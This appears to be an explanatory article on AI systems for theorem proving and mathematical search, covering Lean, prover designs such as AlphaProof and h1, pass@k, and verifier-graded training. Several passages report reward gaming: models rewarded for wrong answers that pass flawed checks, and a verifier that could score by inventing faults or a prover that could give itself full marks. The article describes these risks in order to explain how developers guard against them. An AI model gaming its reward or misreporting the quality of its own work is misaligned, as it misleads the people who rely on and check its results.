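# AI for mathematical proof and search: measured progress and the incentives it gives AI developers

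## What does it mean for a machine to prove a theorem?

Automated theorem proving means using computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements, and formal verification means using them to check proofs. Both are about as old as artificial intelligence. In 1956, one of the first AI programs proved theorems in logic. For decades afterwards, such programs did well only in narrow areas of mathematics, and few mathematicians used them. In the 2020s, developers began to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write proofs. Some of these systems have since produced results that mathematicians had looked for but not found.

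Perhaps the most striking claim so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the firm's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times, the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. It is written in the programming language Lean. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the result. According to the newspaper, this machine check was the closest thing to confirmation then available.

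Proving a stated claim is one of several jobs people give to AI systems for mathematics. Someone supplies a precise statement, such as that there are infinitely many primes, and the system has to produce an argument that proves or disproves it.

Another job is to find a construction, an explicit object that settles or improves a mathematical claim, such as a set, a graph or a counterexample. Euler conjectured that a sum of two, three or four positive fifth powers is never a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this with a computer search that found 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check the equation with a few minutes of arithmetic, without knowing how the search worked.

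Discovering an algorithm is different again, because a new algorithm has to give the right answer on every input and be faster than the old one. The school method for multiplying 10a + b by 10c + d uses four smaller products: ac, ad, bc and bd. Anatoly Karatsuba noticed in 1960 that three are enough, since ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. A line of algebra shows that the trick is correct, but one has to count or measure the gain in speed.

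A verifier is whatever judges a candidate answer. It may be a proof checker, a scoring program, another model or a person, and much depends on which of these the problem allows.

### Formal and informal proof

Mathematicians normally publish informal proofs, arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that other mathematicians read and judge. For example, if a and b are even, then a = s + s and b = t + t for some integers s and t, so a + b = (s + t) + (s + t), which is also even. The last step reorders four terms without explanation, and readers accept it. Research papers skip much larger steps, which referees have to fill in. This can take years for a long argument, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, a German article on proof checkers, points out, and mistakes still reach print.

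A formal proof is written so that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step against fixed logical rules. Most AI-made formal proofs are written in the proof assistant Lean. According to Lean's own history, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Rocq, Isabelle and Mizar are older proof assistants.

Only a small part of a proof assistant has to be right for its verdicts to be right. That part is the kernel, which accepts or rejects each step. Lean's language reference describes a minimal kernel that does nothing except check finished proofs. The rest of the software, which helps people write those proofs, is much larger and may well contain bugs, but the worst that a bug there can cause is "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof", in the words of Lean's chapter on tactics. The design goes back to LCF, a system that Robin Milner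 built in the 1970s, as *Tactics Reference* recounts. (Kernels can have bugs too, and a flawless check of the wrong statement is worth little.)

Proving theorems from bare logical rules would be impractical. According to Spektrum, deriving 2 + 2 = 4 from the usual axioms of mathematics takes more than 26,000 steps. Lean users therefore build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, and cite its results by name instead of proving them again. In August 2026, Rothgang (2026) wrote in *Introduction to Mathlib* that the library contained 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, but that software had generated many of them.

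Formalising by hand is slow. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in Bonn, told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof takes days or weeks to formalise, even when the library already holds every concept the proof needs. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal statements or proofs into a formal language, is meant to remove this labour. Rothgang lists AI formalisations of several hard results, including the Green–Tao theorem on primes and the odd order theorem in group theory. People had already formalised the odd order theorem by hand in 2012.

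Translating a mathematical statement into formal language can introduce errors that no kernel detects. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied symbol by symbol from a textbook may mean something different. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) calls this a common mistake and describes a prototype tool that warns of it.

### A short proof in Lean

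Here is the argument about even numbers in Lean, adapted from a tutorial by the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024).

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem evens_add_to_even (a : ℤ) (ha : Even a)
    (b : ℤ) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

The code begins with the statement that if two integers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The assumptions that a and b are even are named `ha` and `hb`. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that turn the current proof goal into simpler goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Mathlib defines "n is even" to mean that n = r + r for some r, and the whole proof consists of using this definition to write a and b in that form, then writing a + b in the same form.

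| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := ha` | `Even (a + b)` | `Even (a + b)` | Adds a number s and the fact a = s + s |
| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hb` | `Even (a + b)` | `Even (a + b)` | Adds a number t and the fact b = t + t |
| `use s + t` | `Even (a + b)` | `a + b = (s + t) + (s + t)` | Proposes s + t as the required r |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | `a + b = (s + t) + (s + t)` | `(s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t)` | Replaces a and b by their known values |
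| `ring` | `(s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t)` | none | Proves the identity by the rules of algebra |

Most of this is bookkeeping, but `use s + t` is a small construction, because the author has to name the number whose double is a + b. Lean can accept a step that leads to a dead end without warning. If the author had typed `use s` instead, Lean would have shown the new goal a + b = s + s, which is false unless b is zero.

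The tactics build a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic, and the kernel checks this term. Users can also write such terms more or less directly, as Lean's official tutorial does for the same theorem. Lean can also search the library for a ready-made answer. When ZIB tried this on the theorem, the command `exact?` returned a correct one-line proof that is much harder to follow than the one above.

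### Why finding is harder than checking

Lean checks the proof by running five commands in order, but a person or program trying to find the proof has to choose the right command five times. If b commands look plausible at each step and the proof takes d commands, there are b^d possible sequences, while the work of checking any one of them grows only in proportion to d.

With b = 10 possible commands at each step and d = 5 steps, there are 100,000 sequences, and a machine that tries a million per second can try them all in a tenth of a second. With d = 20 there are 10²⁰ sequences, and the same machine would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years, to try them all, although checking the right one would still only require running 20 commands.

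The formula is crude. It underestimates the search because `use` accepts any expression, which makes the number of choices unlimited. It also overestimates the search because many sequences may work. For example, the proof above still works if the two `obtain` lines are swapped. If k of the b^d sequences succeed, blind guessing needs about b^d/k attempts on average.

Reducing either b or d shrinks the search. A guide that narrows ten options to two, and always keeps a good one, reduces b and leaves 2²⁰ sequences, about a million, which the machine can check in a second. Splitting the problem reduces d. If somebody breaks the 20-step proof into four lemmas of five steps each, only 4 × 10⁵ sequences remain. But somebody has to guess the lemmas, and in research mathematics that is often most of the difficulty. Modern AI provers use learned guesses both to narrow the options and to split the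 problem.

### Before language models

The Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. For one theorem, it found a shorter proof than the book's. It already used rules of thumb to keep the search small.

Twenty years later Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that neighbouring regions differ. The two mathematicians devised the argument, which reduced the theorem to well over a thousand configurations, and the computer only checked these cases. Many of their colleagues disliked a proof that nobody could read in full. A formal version in Rocq followed in 2005, which meant that readers had to trust Rocq's kernel instead of special-purpose code.

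The proof of the Robbins conjecture is closer to what people now mean by a machine proof. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a short list of equations is enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The equations say that + is commutative and associative, and that n(n(n(y) + x) + n(x + y)) = x, where n stands for "not". Steve Winker had shown that the answer is yes if every such algebra contains elements c and d with n(c + d) = n(c). William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave his program EQP the assumption that no such pair exists, and on 10 October 1996 it derived a contradiction. McCune's paper *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* reports that the successful search took about eight days on one processor and used 30 megabytes of memory.

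McCune guided the machine's search by watching the output, adjusting the search and running it again. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation* reports fourteen searches of several days each, with different settings, before one succeeded. In a statement reprinted in Mathesis Universalis (1997), McCune wrote that it was "not a simple matter of giving the conjecture and pushing a button". Later AI results have also raised the question of how much of the work was the machine's.

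Another approach uses SAT solvers, which decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used one to settle the old question of whether the natural numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c². They gave each number a variable that is true if the number belongs to one part and false if it belongs to the other, and required that the three variables for each triple not all be equal. No assignment satisfies these conditions for the numbers up to 7,825, so no such split exists. Trying every assignment would mean checking 2⁷⁸²⁵ cases, a number with 2,356 digits. The solver pruned almost all of them, and the computation took about two days on 800 cores.

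It also left a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which strains the idea that checking is cheap. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run of the same problem. Solving took 508 days of processor time, and checking the result with a formally verified program took 2,608. Checking is cheap relative to the length of the proof, and a proof can be very long. (The checker in that run was also an early, slow version.)

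Mathlib split off from Lean in the summer of 2017 and grew from 15,000 to 140,000 lines in two years, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019). The Lean community's *2021* review gives 44,038 theorems at the end of 2020, and the figure for August 2026 is more than six times as high. In *2 million*, van Doorn (2025) announced that the library had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025. Mizar's library and Isabelle's archive have more lines, 3.7 million and 4.8 million according to Baanen and colleagues, though about half of the archive's articles concern algorithms. Mathlib is attractive because it is a single connected library broad enough for current research. In 2023 Terence Tao and others used it to formalise a new proof of Marton's conjecture, in additive combinatorics. The formalisation took three weeks and was finished before they submitted the paper.

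### Language models and rewards

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. Developers set its billions of parameters by fitting them to very large collections of text, including mathematics and code. The model produces new text by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities, and that text can be an English sentence or a Lean tactic. A model that puts most of its probability on two or three sensible tactics reduces b in the search described above. But its output is a guess, and a fluent informal proof may contain a false step that looks much like a true one.

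Reinforcement learning is a way to improve such guesses by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a procedure scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more probable. No one has to supply a worked solution, but the problems must be of the right difficulty. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model has nothing to learn from.

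The reward in training can come from people, who are slow, expensive and open to persuasion. A verifiable reward comes instead from a program that checks the answer. For a formal proof, the reward can be 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if not. For a construction, it can be a score, such as the size of a set that satisfies the required conditions. For a competition problem with a numerical answer, the program compares the model's number with the known one. This is a weaker test, because bad reasoning sometimes produces the right number. Mathematics has many problems that can be checked this way, and a computer can run the checks millions of times. But training rewards whatever passes the check, including wrong answers that pass because the check is flawed.

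Developers also run models as agents, which work in a loop with memory and tools such as Lean or a code interpreter, and sometimes exchange messages with other copies. They use agents for long-horizon tasks, which take a skilled person days or longer and require many dependent steps. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never detects its errors completes 100 dependent steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time. If a kernel checks each step, it rejects a failed one immediately and the agent can try another.

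## How do AI systems search for formal proofs?

AI provers differ mainly in how much they write before Lean checks it. Some propose one tactic, let Lean run it, look at the remaining goals and propose another. Others write a complete proof, read the error messages and repair it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made the step-by-step design famous, but by late 2026 the strongest provers were mostly general language models that write and repair longer passages of Lean code.

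### Searching one tactic at a time

Suppose a program has to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every natural number n. The tactic `induction n` replaces this goal with two others: the claim for 0, and the claim for n + 1 assuming it holds for n. The program must prove both, but it can work on them separately because neither proof depends on the other. If induction doesn't lead to a proof, the program can go back to the original goal and try a different tactic.

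The program records its search in an AND-OR tree. Goals are OR nodes because one successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, and tactics are AND nodes because every goal a tactic leaves must be proved.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe an open-source prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. One small language model plays two roles in it. As the actor, it proposes tactics for a goal. As the critic, it estimates how much proof is still missing below that goal. The search starts from the theorem and repeats three steps:

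1. The program walks down the tree to a goal that it has not yet explored. It prefers branches that the actor and the critic rate highly, but it also gives little-tried ones a chance.
2. The actor proposes several tactics for that goal. Lean runs them immediately, and the program discards those that fail and adds the goals that the others leave.
3. The critic rates the new goals, and the program updates its estimates for everything above them.

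The critic estimates depth, which is the number of tactics on the longest branch of the remaining proof. Suppose one tactic leaves two goals of estimated depth 3 and 7, and another leaves a single goal of estimated depth 9. The first gives a total depth of 1 + 7 = 8 and the second gives 1 + 9 = 10, so the search prioritizes the first. If no branch divides again, the first tactic leads to a longer proof overall, with eleven tactics instead of ten.

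Much of the engineering goes into avoiding wasted work. In one run of NanoProof, 18 per cent of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path, and the program dropped them. The actor proposed the same tactic more than once at 32 per cent of goals. Forcing it to propose more varied tactics raised the score on a validation set by 2 percentage points when the search budget was small.

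ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) also reports that errors by the critic trained for its geometry program could lower performance in long searches. A tactic that runs without an error has not necessarily passed the kernel. Kripner and Straka found that Lean's interactive interface had accepted some invalid proofs, so they recheck every finished proof as ordinary Lean code.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024, after it and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The full paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* on 12 November 2025 (Nature Asia, 2025).

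Reinforcement learning needs far more problems than people have written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the developers fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean statements. The lectures put the training set at 80 million formal problems, which would be about 80 for each original. Only the statements needed translating, because the search had to find the proofs. Even a bad translation could be useful, because Lean can check a proof of the translated statement even if it differs from the intended problem.

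AlphaProof then learned by expert iteration, a loop in which the system attempts many problems, trains its model on the proofs that Lean accepts, and attempts more problems with the improved model. The search acts as the expert, because model and search together find proofs that the model alone would miss. After training, the model may immediately guess a tactic that it previously found only by searching, so the search can go deeper. NanoProof's version of the loop also tidies the proofs before training on them. In one run, the program could shorten 59 per cent of the proofs longer than one tactic.

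For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeats the training on a single target, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates variants of the target, then trains only on the target and those variants. Rute (2024), in the Lean community's chat, relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. A variant might restrict the claim to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. Some variants are easy enough to prove, so the model has successes to learn from before it proves the target.

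All this takes a lot of compute. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), also from ByteDance, reports that AlphaProof used roughly 500 TPU-days per problem on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems in Lean. That is equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 500 days on each problem, though the figure comes from a competitor. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total compute, but it is a much weaker prover.

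### Writing the whole proof and repairing it

A whole-proof prover reads the statement, writes the entire proof from `by` to the last line, and only then runs Lean. Because the proof is written as ordinary text, any language model can do this without special search software. But the model does not see the intermediate goals as it writes, so it has to predict which goals each tactic will leave.

*ProofBridge* (2025) describes how Lean applies a proof's tactics in order and, when one fails, identifies it in an error message. But the mistake may be in a previous tactic. In the earlier proof about even numbers, writing `use s` by mistake would cause no error until `ring`, two lines later.

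In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write whole proofs, rewarding it when Lean accepted them. They also added a tree search, so the two designs have overlapped for some time. Goedel-Prover-V2 added the use of Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2 set the record of its time with models 20 times smaller than DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

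Requena and colleagues also measured how much repair helps. Their agent, AxProverBase, has a general model write a proof, compiles it and returns any errors so the model can try again. They added one component at a time and tested each version on 100 PutnamBench problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Feedback from Lean helped most, followed by memory, while searching Mathlib helped less. The best form of memory was a short set of notes that the model rewrote after each failure. These notes led to 7 per cent more proofs than showing the model its last five attempts in full, at 20 per cent lower cost.

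### Lemmas, sketches and subgoals

Because long proofs are hard to write in one attempt, Seed-Prover first writes lemmas, each of which Lean can check separately, and then derives the theorem from them. Every later attempt can use the lemmas Lean has already accepted.

On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures, for example that an unknown function is injective or periodic, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days, it has collected several thousand facts. It ranks them partly by how often its proof attempts succeeded, because the lemmas it rarely managed to prove were often crucial.

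Other provers start from a sketch, a proof with gaps. In Lean the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. Here is a sketch of a proof that 6 always divides n(n + 1)(2n + 1):

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (2 * n + 1) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (2 * n + 1) := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (2 * n + 1) := by sorry
  omega
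```

The tactic `omega`, which handles simple integer arithmetic, derives the theorem from `h2` and `h3`. Only the two gaps remain, and separate copies of a prover can work on them at the same time. But a sketch that compiles can still be useless. If `h3` had 12 in place of 3, the theorem would still follow, but `h3` would be false, since n = 1 gives 6.

Requena and colleagues describe Hilbert, a 2025 prover that applies this idea recursively. If it cannot prove a theorem directly, it writes a sketch, turns each gap into a separate theorem and repeats the process on each one. *Seed-Prover 1.5* adds a check for false gaps. One model writes a proof in prose, another turns it into a sketch, and a third tries to prove or disprove each gap in Lean. If the third model disproves a gap, the system rewrites the sketch. If it can neither prove nor disprove the gap, the system splits it further.

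The ByteDance team trained the sketch-writing model by reinforcement learning too. A sketch earns the reward only if it compiles, contains at least three lemmas and gets a high enough mark from a language model. The language model judges whether the lemmas are sensible and easier than the theorem, and unlike the kernel, it can be wrong.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 splits theorems into subgoals mainly to make training data, turning successful proofs of the subgoals into worked examples. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, is more like AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle as a fine-tuned search model with tree search and an additional stage of informal reasoning.

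### The value of another attempt

Provers make random choices, so a prover that has failed may succeed if someone runs it again. Researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

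If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent takes 459 attempts, because the probability that all k attempts fail, 0.99^k, must be at most 0.01, which requires k ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2. Making this many attempts is reasonable when Lean can reject the failures and nobody has to read them.

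The formula is correct for repeated attempts at one problem by an unchanged model that starts afresh each time. It overestimates the share of a benchmark solved if p varies between problems and the average is used. Suppose a model has p = 0.02 on half the problems and p = 0 on the other half. The average is 0.01, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only about 43 per cent of the benchmark, and more attempts could never raise that above 50 per cent. Requena and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without feedback, each model they used solved about 5 per cent of their test set in 20 attempts per problem, and repetition helped only with the easier theorems.

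Attempts are also not independent when later ones learn from earlier ones, and here the dependence is the whole point. The Seed-Prover team reports that its model needed a budget of 8,192 fresh attempts to prove one problem from the 2022 olympiad. When the model could repair its proofs, a budget of 64 to 256 written proofs was enough. (This is a single problem, so the ratio may not be typical.)

One attempt can also involve far more work in one system than in another. Requena and colleagues compare AxProverBase with Hilbert, which solves about the same share of PutnamBench problems with one attempt at each (pass@1). AxProverBase used 4.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, and Hilbert used about 1,880 million.

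### Which design leads now

Aarhus University, which employs a co-author of AlphaProof's successor, says the strongest current systems are typically "agentic harnesses" on general models. A harness is the program around a model that runs it as an agent. The open question is how much the harness should prescribe what the model does.

That successor, AlphaProof Nexus, prescribes much of the search procedure. Google DeepMind presented it in May 2026 in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). According to *OEIS Open* (2026), many agents develop a shared collection of proof sketches and can call the original AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, so tree search is now one of several tools. An unfinished proof has no objective score, so other models rank the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these rankings into chess-style ratings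 and mostly develops the highest-rated sketches.

Other systems from 2026 focus on reusing lemmas. LEAP shares them between branches of one proof, and *ProofEvolve* (2026) carries them from one theorem to the next.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, doubt that most of this machinery is necessary. Their prover, h1, lets a general model edit a Lean file. Lean checks every edit, and the model can search Mathlib at any time. If the model submits a proof that fails, or goes on too long without submitting one, another call to a language model summarises the progress and the work continues from there. This repeats until a proof passes or the money runs out. The model gets no instructions to plan, write a sketch or split the problem.

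The researchers ran h1 with the same models as its rivals. One rival, Goedel-Architect, builds a graph of lemmas and assigns the lemmas to separate agents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 597 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in the best of four runs, at an estimated $1.47 per problem. With the same model, h1 solved 598 in a single run, at $1.08 per problem.

They also compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that both systems had solved at least once. A single attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full Nexus system succeeded 76 per cent of the time, at $317 per success. On these problems, letting one attempt run longer was also cheaper than starting several, although several attempts reached higher success rates once the budget was large enough.

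This is good evidence that a simple loop around a strong model is now the design that others need to improve on, but it comes from the people who built h1. They acknowledge that models may have seen some benchmark problems in training, which would narrow the gap between a simple loop and an elaborate one. One exception is another Erdős problem, number 125, which Nexus solved while all sixteen of h1's attempts ended with Lean running out of time. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems have reportedly solved all of PutnamBench, so the benchmark now distinguishes the best systems only by cost.

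Simple loops also vary widely in how many problems they solve. With the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of Requena and colleagues' 100 test problems, while AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase writes a complete proof every time, whereas h1 makes small changes and gets the result of each one. This makes h1 similar to the old tactic-by-tactic provers, except that it keeps no search tree.

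Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether tree search with a small model could compete if both sides had equal compute. They built NanoProof partly so that others could study the question.

### Where the search gets stuck

Many failures come from mistakes about the library. In Requena and colleagues' tests, the most common errors were citing the wrong Mathlib theorem or tactic and misusing the right one. Models also write code that fits outdated versions of Mathlib. Faulty imports, the lines that load parts of the library, caused 56 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors but only 1.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Loading all of Mathlib at the start, as h1 does, removes these import errors. Looking things up helps with the other errors. Without its tools for searching the library, inspecting goals and testing fragments, h1 solved 49 of the 100 PutnamBench problems instead of 69,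 and 49 of 100 harder algebra problems instead of 63. Requena and colleagues found a smaller benefit from searching, probably because AxProverBase allows only one round of searches before each new proof.

If a proof needs a definition that is not in Mathlib, somebody has to write that definition before a search can find the proof. The ByteDance team avoided this problem for olympiad geometry, which Mathlib covers poorly, by building a separate program. A model suggests extra points and lines, and a rule-based engine derives everything that follows from them. After a person supplied a formal version of the geometry problem from the 2025 olympiad, the program solved it in two seconds.

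Mistranslated statements also waste effort, because the prover may spend its whole budget trying to prove a false claim. Letting it try to disprove the statement as well helps with this. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 statements from a public collection of open conjectures in Lean, and it exposed several mistranslations by finding short disproofs. One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces, in which the translator had omitted a hypothesis. This method catches only false statements, so if a mistranslated statement is true and easy to prove, the prover will prove it and nothing will look wrong.

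When a goal has no obvious intermediate lemma, provers guess many, as Seed-Prover does with its conjectures, or derive them from a prose proof. The gain from these methods is hard to isolate. The Lean agent in *Seed-Prover 1.5* solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems (54 per cent) by itself, and the full system with sketches and recursive splitting solved 88 per cent, but on a different budget.

Persistence may achieve some of the same effect. For one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, the developers of another prover, Numina-Lean-Agent, used a special workflow with several cooperating agents and a $1,000 budget. GPT-5.2 solved the same problem in h1's plain loop for $81.52. The instructions also matter. On six Erdős problems, a single attempt with detailed instructions, which included not giving up because a problem was open, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions,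 each with the same budget as the single attempt.

During training, success may be too rare to learn from. If a model proves a theorem once in a thousand tries on average, 32 attempts have only a 3 per cent chance of producing any proof, by the pass@k formula. Problems the model always solves are just as uninformative.

Developers therefore choose training problems that the model solves only some of the time. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) used only theorems that its model had proved between 2 and 16 times in 32 attempts. NanoProof adjusts its selection throughout training, giving less weight to theorems that it has never proved and to those that it proves reliably. *Seed-Prover 1.5* also filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard, and its success rate during training rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 90 per cent over more than a thousand steps. The rise reflects the whole training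 method, so it does not show how much the filtering contributed.

Filtering discards the hardest problems, which are the ones developers most want to solve. For problems that were too hard to prove in one pass, the original Seed-Prover generated easier variants and trained on those.

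## How do reasoning models and groups of agents find proofs?

Lean can check only what is written in Lean, and most research mathematics exists only in prose. Developers therefore also train general language models to write informal proofs and check them for mistakes without a kernel. OpenAI's agents worked this way on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and the Lean version of their proof came afterwards.

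### Reasoning at length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working can contain calculations, false starts and changes of plan. Each token takes computation to generate, so a developer can use more computation on a hard problem by letting the model write for longer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described a way to train such models using verifiable rewards on problems with known answers. As training went on, the model's written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model more often redid earlier steps, although nobody had shown it examples of this. Redoing steps presumably led to the right answer, and so to the reward, more often.

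This reward doesn't work for proofs, because a proof has no final number to compare with a known one. OpenAI found some way around this problem in 2025. Its experimental model wrote prose proofs for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the former medallists who graded them for the company gave them a gold-medal score. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. Alexander Wei, one of its developers, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time, rather than a narrow method made for the task. OpenAI published the proofs but did not explain in its announcement how it had scored prose proofs during training.

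### Writing, criticising and revising

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), also at DeepSeek, described their method much more fully in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained one model to grade proofs, then used its grades to reward another model for writing them.

The marking model, called the verifier, lists the faults it finds in a proof and gives a mark. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Human experts marked the first batch of proofs. If the experts gave a proof the mark s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward for accuracy was 1 − |s′ − s|.

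When a proof deserves 0, a verifier can earn that reward in full by inventing a fault and giving the proof 0. The researchers therefore trained a second marker to check whether the listed faults were really in the proof, and made the verifier's reward depend on this check too.

The proof-writing model also grades its own work. The proof's score makes up 76 per cent of the model's reward, and the accuracy of its self-assessment makes up the other 24 per cent. If the proof is fatally flawed, the model gets nothing for giving itself full marks, but 0.24 for describing the flaw correctly and giving itself 0. A correct proof with a correct assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets more reward for reporting a flaw than for leaving it out, and more still for repairing the flaw before it finishes.

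For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and has the verifier review each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring reviews that list faults. It writes a revised proof for every pair. The loop stops when a proof passes all 64 of its reviews, or after 16 rounds.

Reviewing each proof many times is useful because most candidate proofs of a hard theorem are wrong. Suppose 100 proofs out of 10,000 are right, and 90 per cent of the right ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones pass a single review. Then 90 right proofs and 495 wrong ones pass, so about 85 per cent of the proofs that pass are wrong. If a proof has to pass three independent reviews, about 73 right proofs and one wrong proof remain.

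Reviews by the same model may not be independent. If they all miss the same false step, a sixty-fourth review adds very little to the first.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that uses a similar loop on research problems. One part writes a solution and a second looks for errors. A third part revises the solution if the errors are small, and the first part starts again if they are serious. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saves users from reading a bad proof, and it searches the web to avoid inventing references. The second part is still far from reliable at finding errors. When the team ran Aletheia on open Erdős problems, mathematicians graded 200 of the answers it had put forward and found about two-thirds fundamentally flawed.

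Google's AI co-mathematician, another system from 2026, relies more on its user for criticism. It provides a workspace in which agents search the literature, run computations and attempt proofs while the mathematician does something else. The workspace records failed hypotheses, and the mathematician can change the project's aim along the way. This suits research that begins without a precise statement to prove.

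### Why agents work in groups

A developer can run many copies of such a loop at once. If the copies never communicate, this is the repeated sampling described in the last section. The gain can be much larger when copies share what they find, because they can then build on each other's work.

Suppose a proof needs three separate ideas, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given one of them in a day. The chance that one agent finds all three that day is one in a million. If 10,000 agents work alone, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is about 1 per cent. If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to find each idea, so 10,000 agents would almost certainly have all three by the end of the day. With sharing, 100 agents would have about a one in four chance.

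This assumes that the agents recognise a useful idea when they receive it, and that their attempts are independent. Sharing makes the attempts less independent, because a persuasive mistake can spread through a group, and agents that read each other's work may all settle on the same approach. A developer can limit this by keeping several groups apart before pooling their results, as OpenAI did.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

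The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The term ν∆u is friction within the fluid, which tends to smooth out the motion. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

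The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. Statements A and B are that a fluid with a smooth starting motion and no outside force will always move smoothly, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Statements C and D are that the motion can break down in the same two settings, with a smooth outside force allowed.

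In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. According to the paper, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed grows without bound within a finite time. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster as it narrows.

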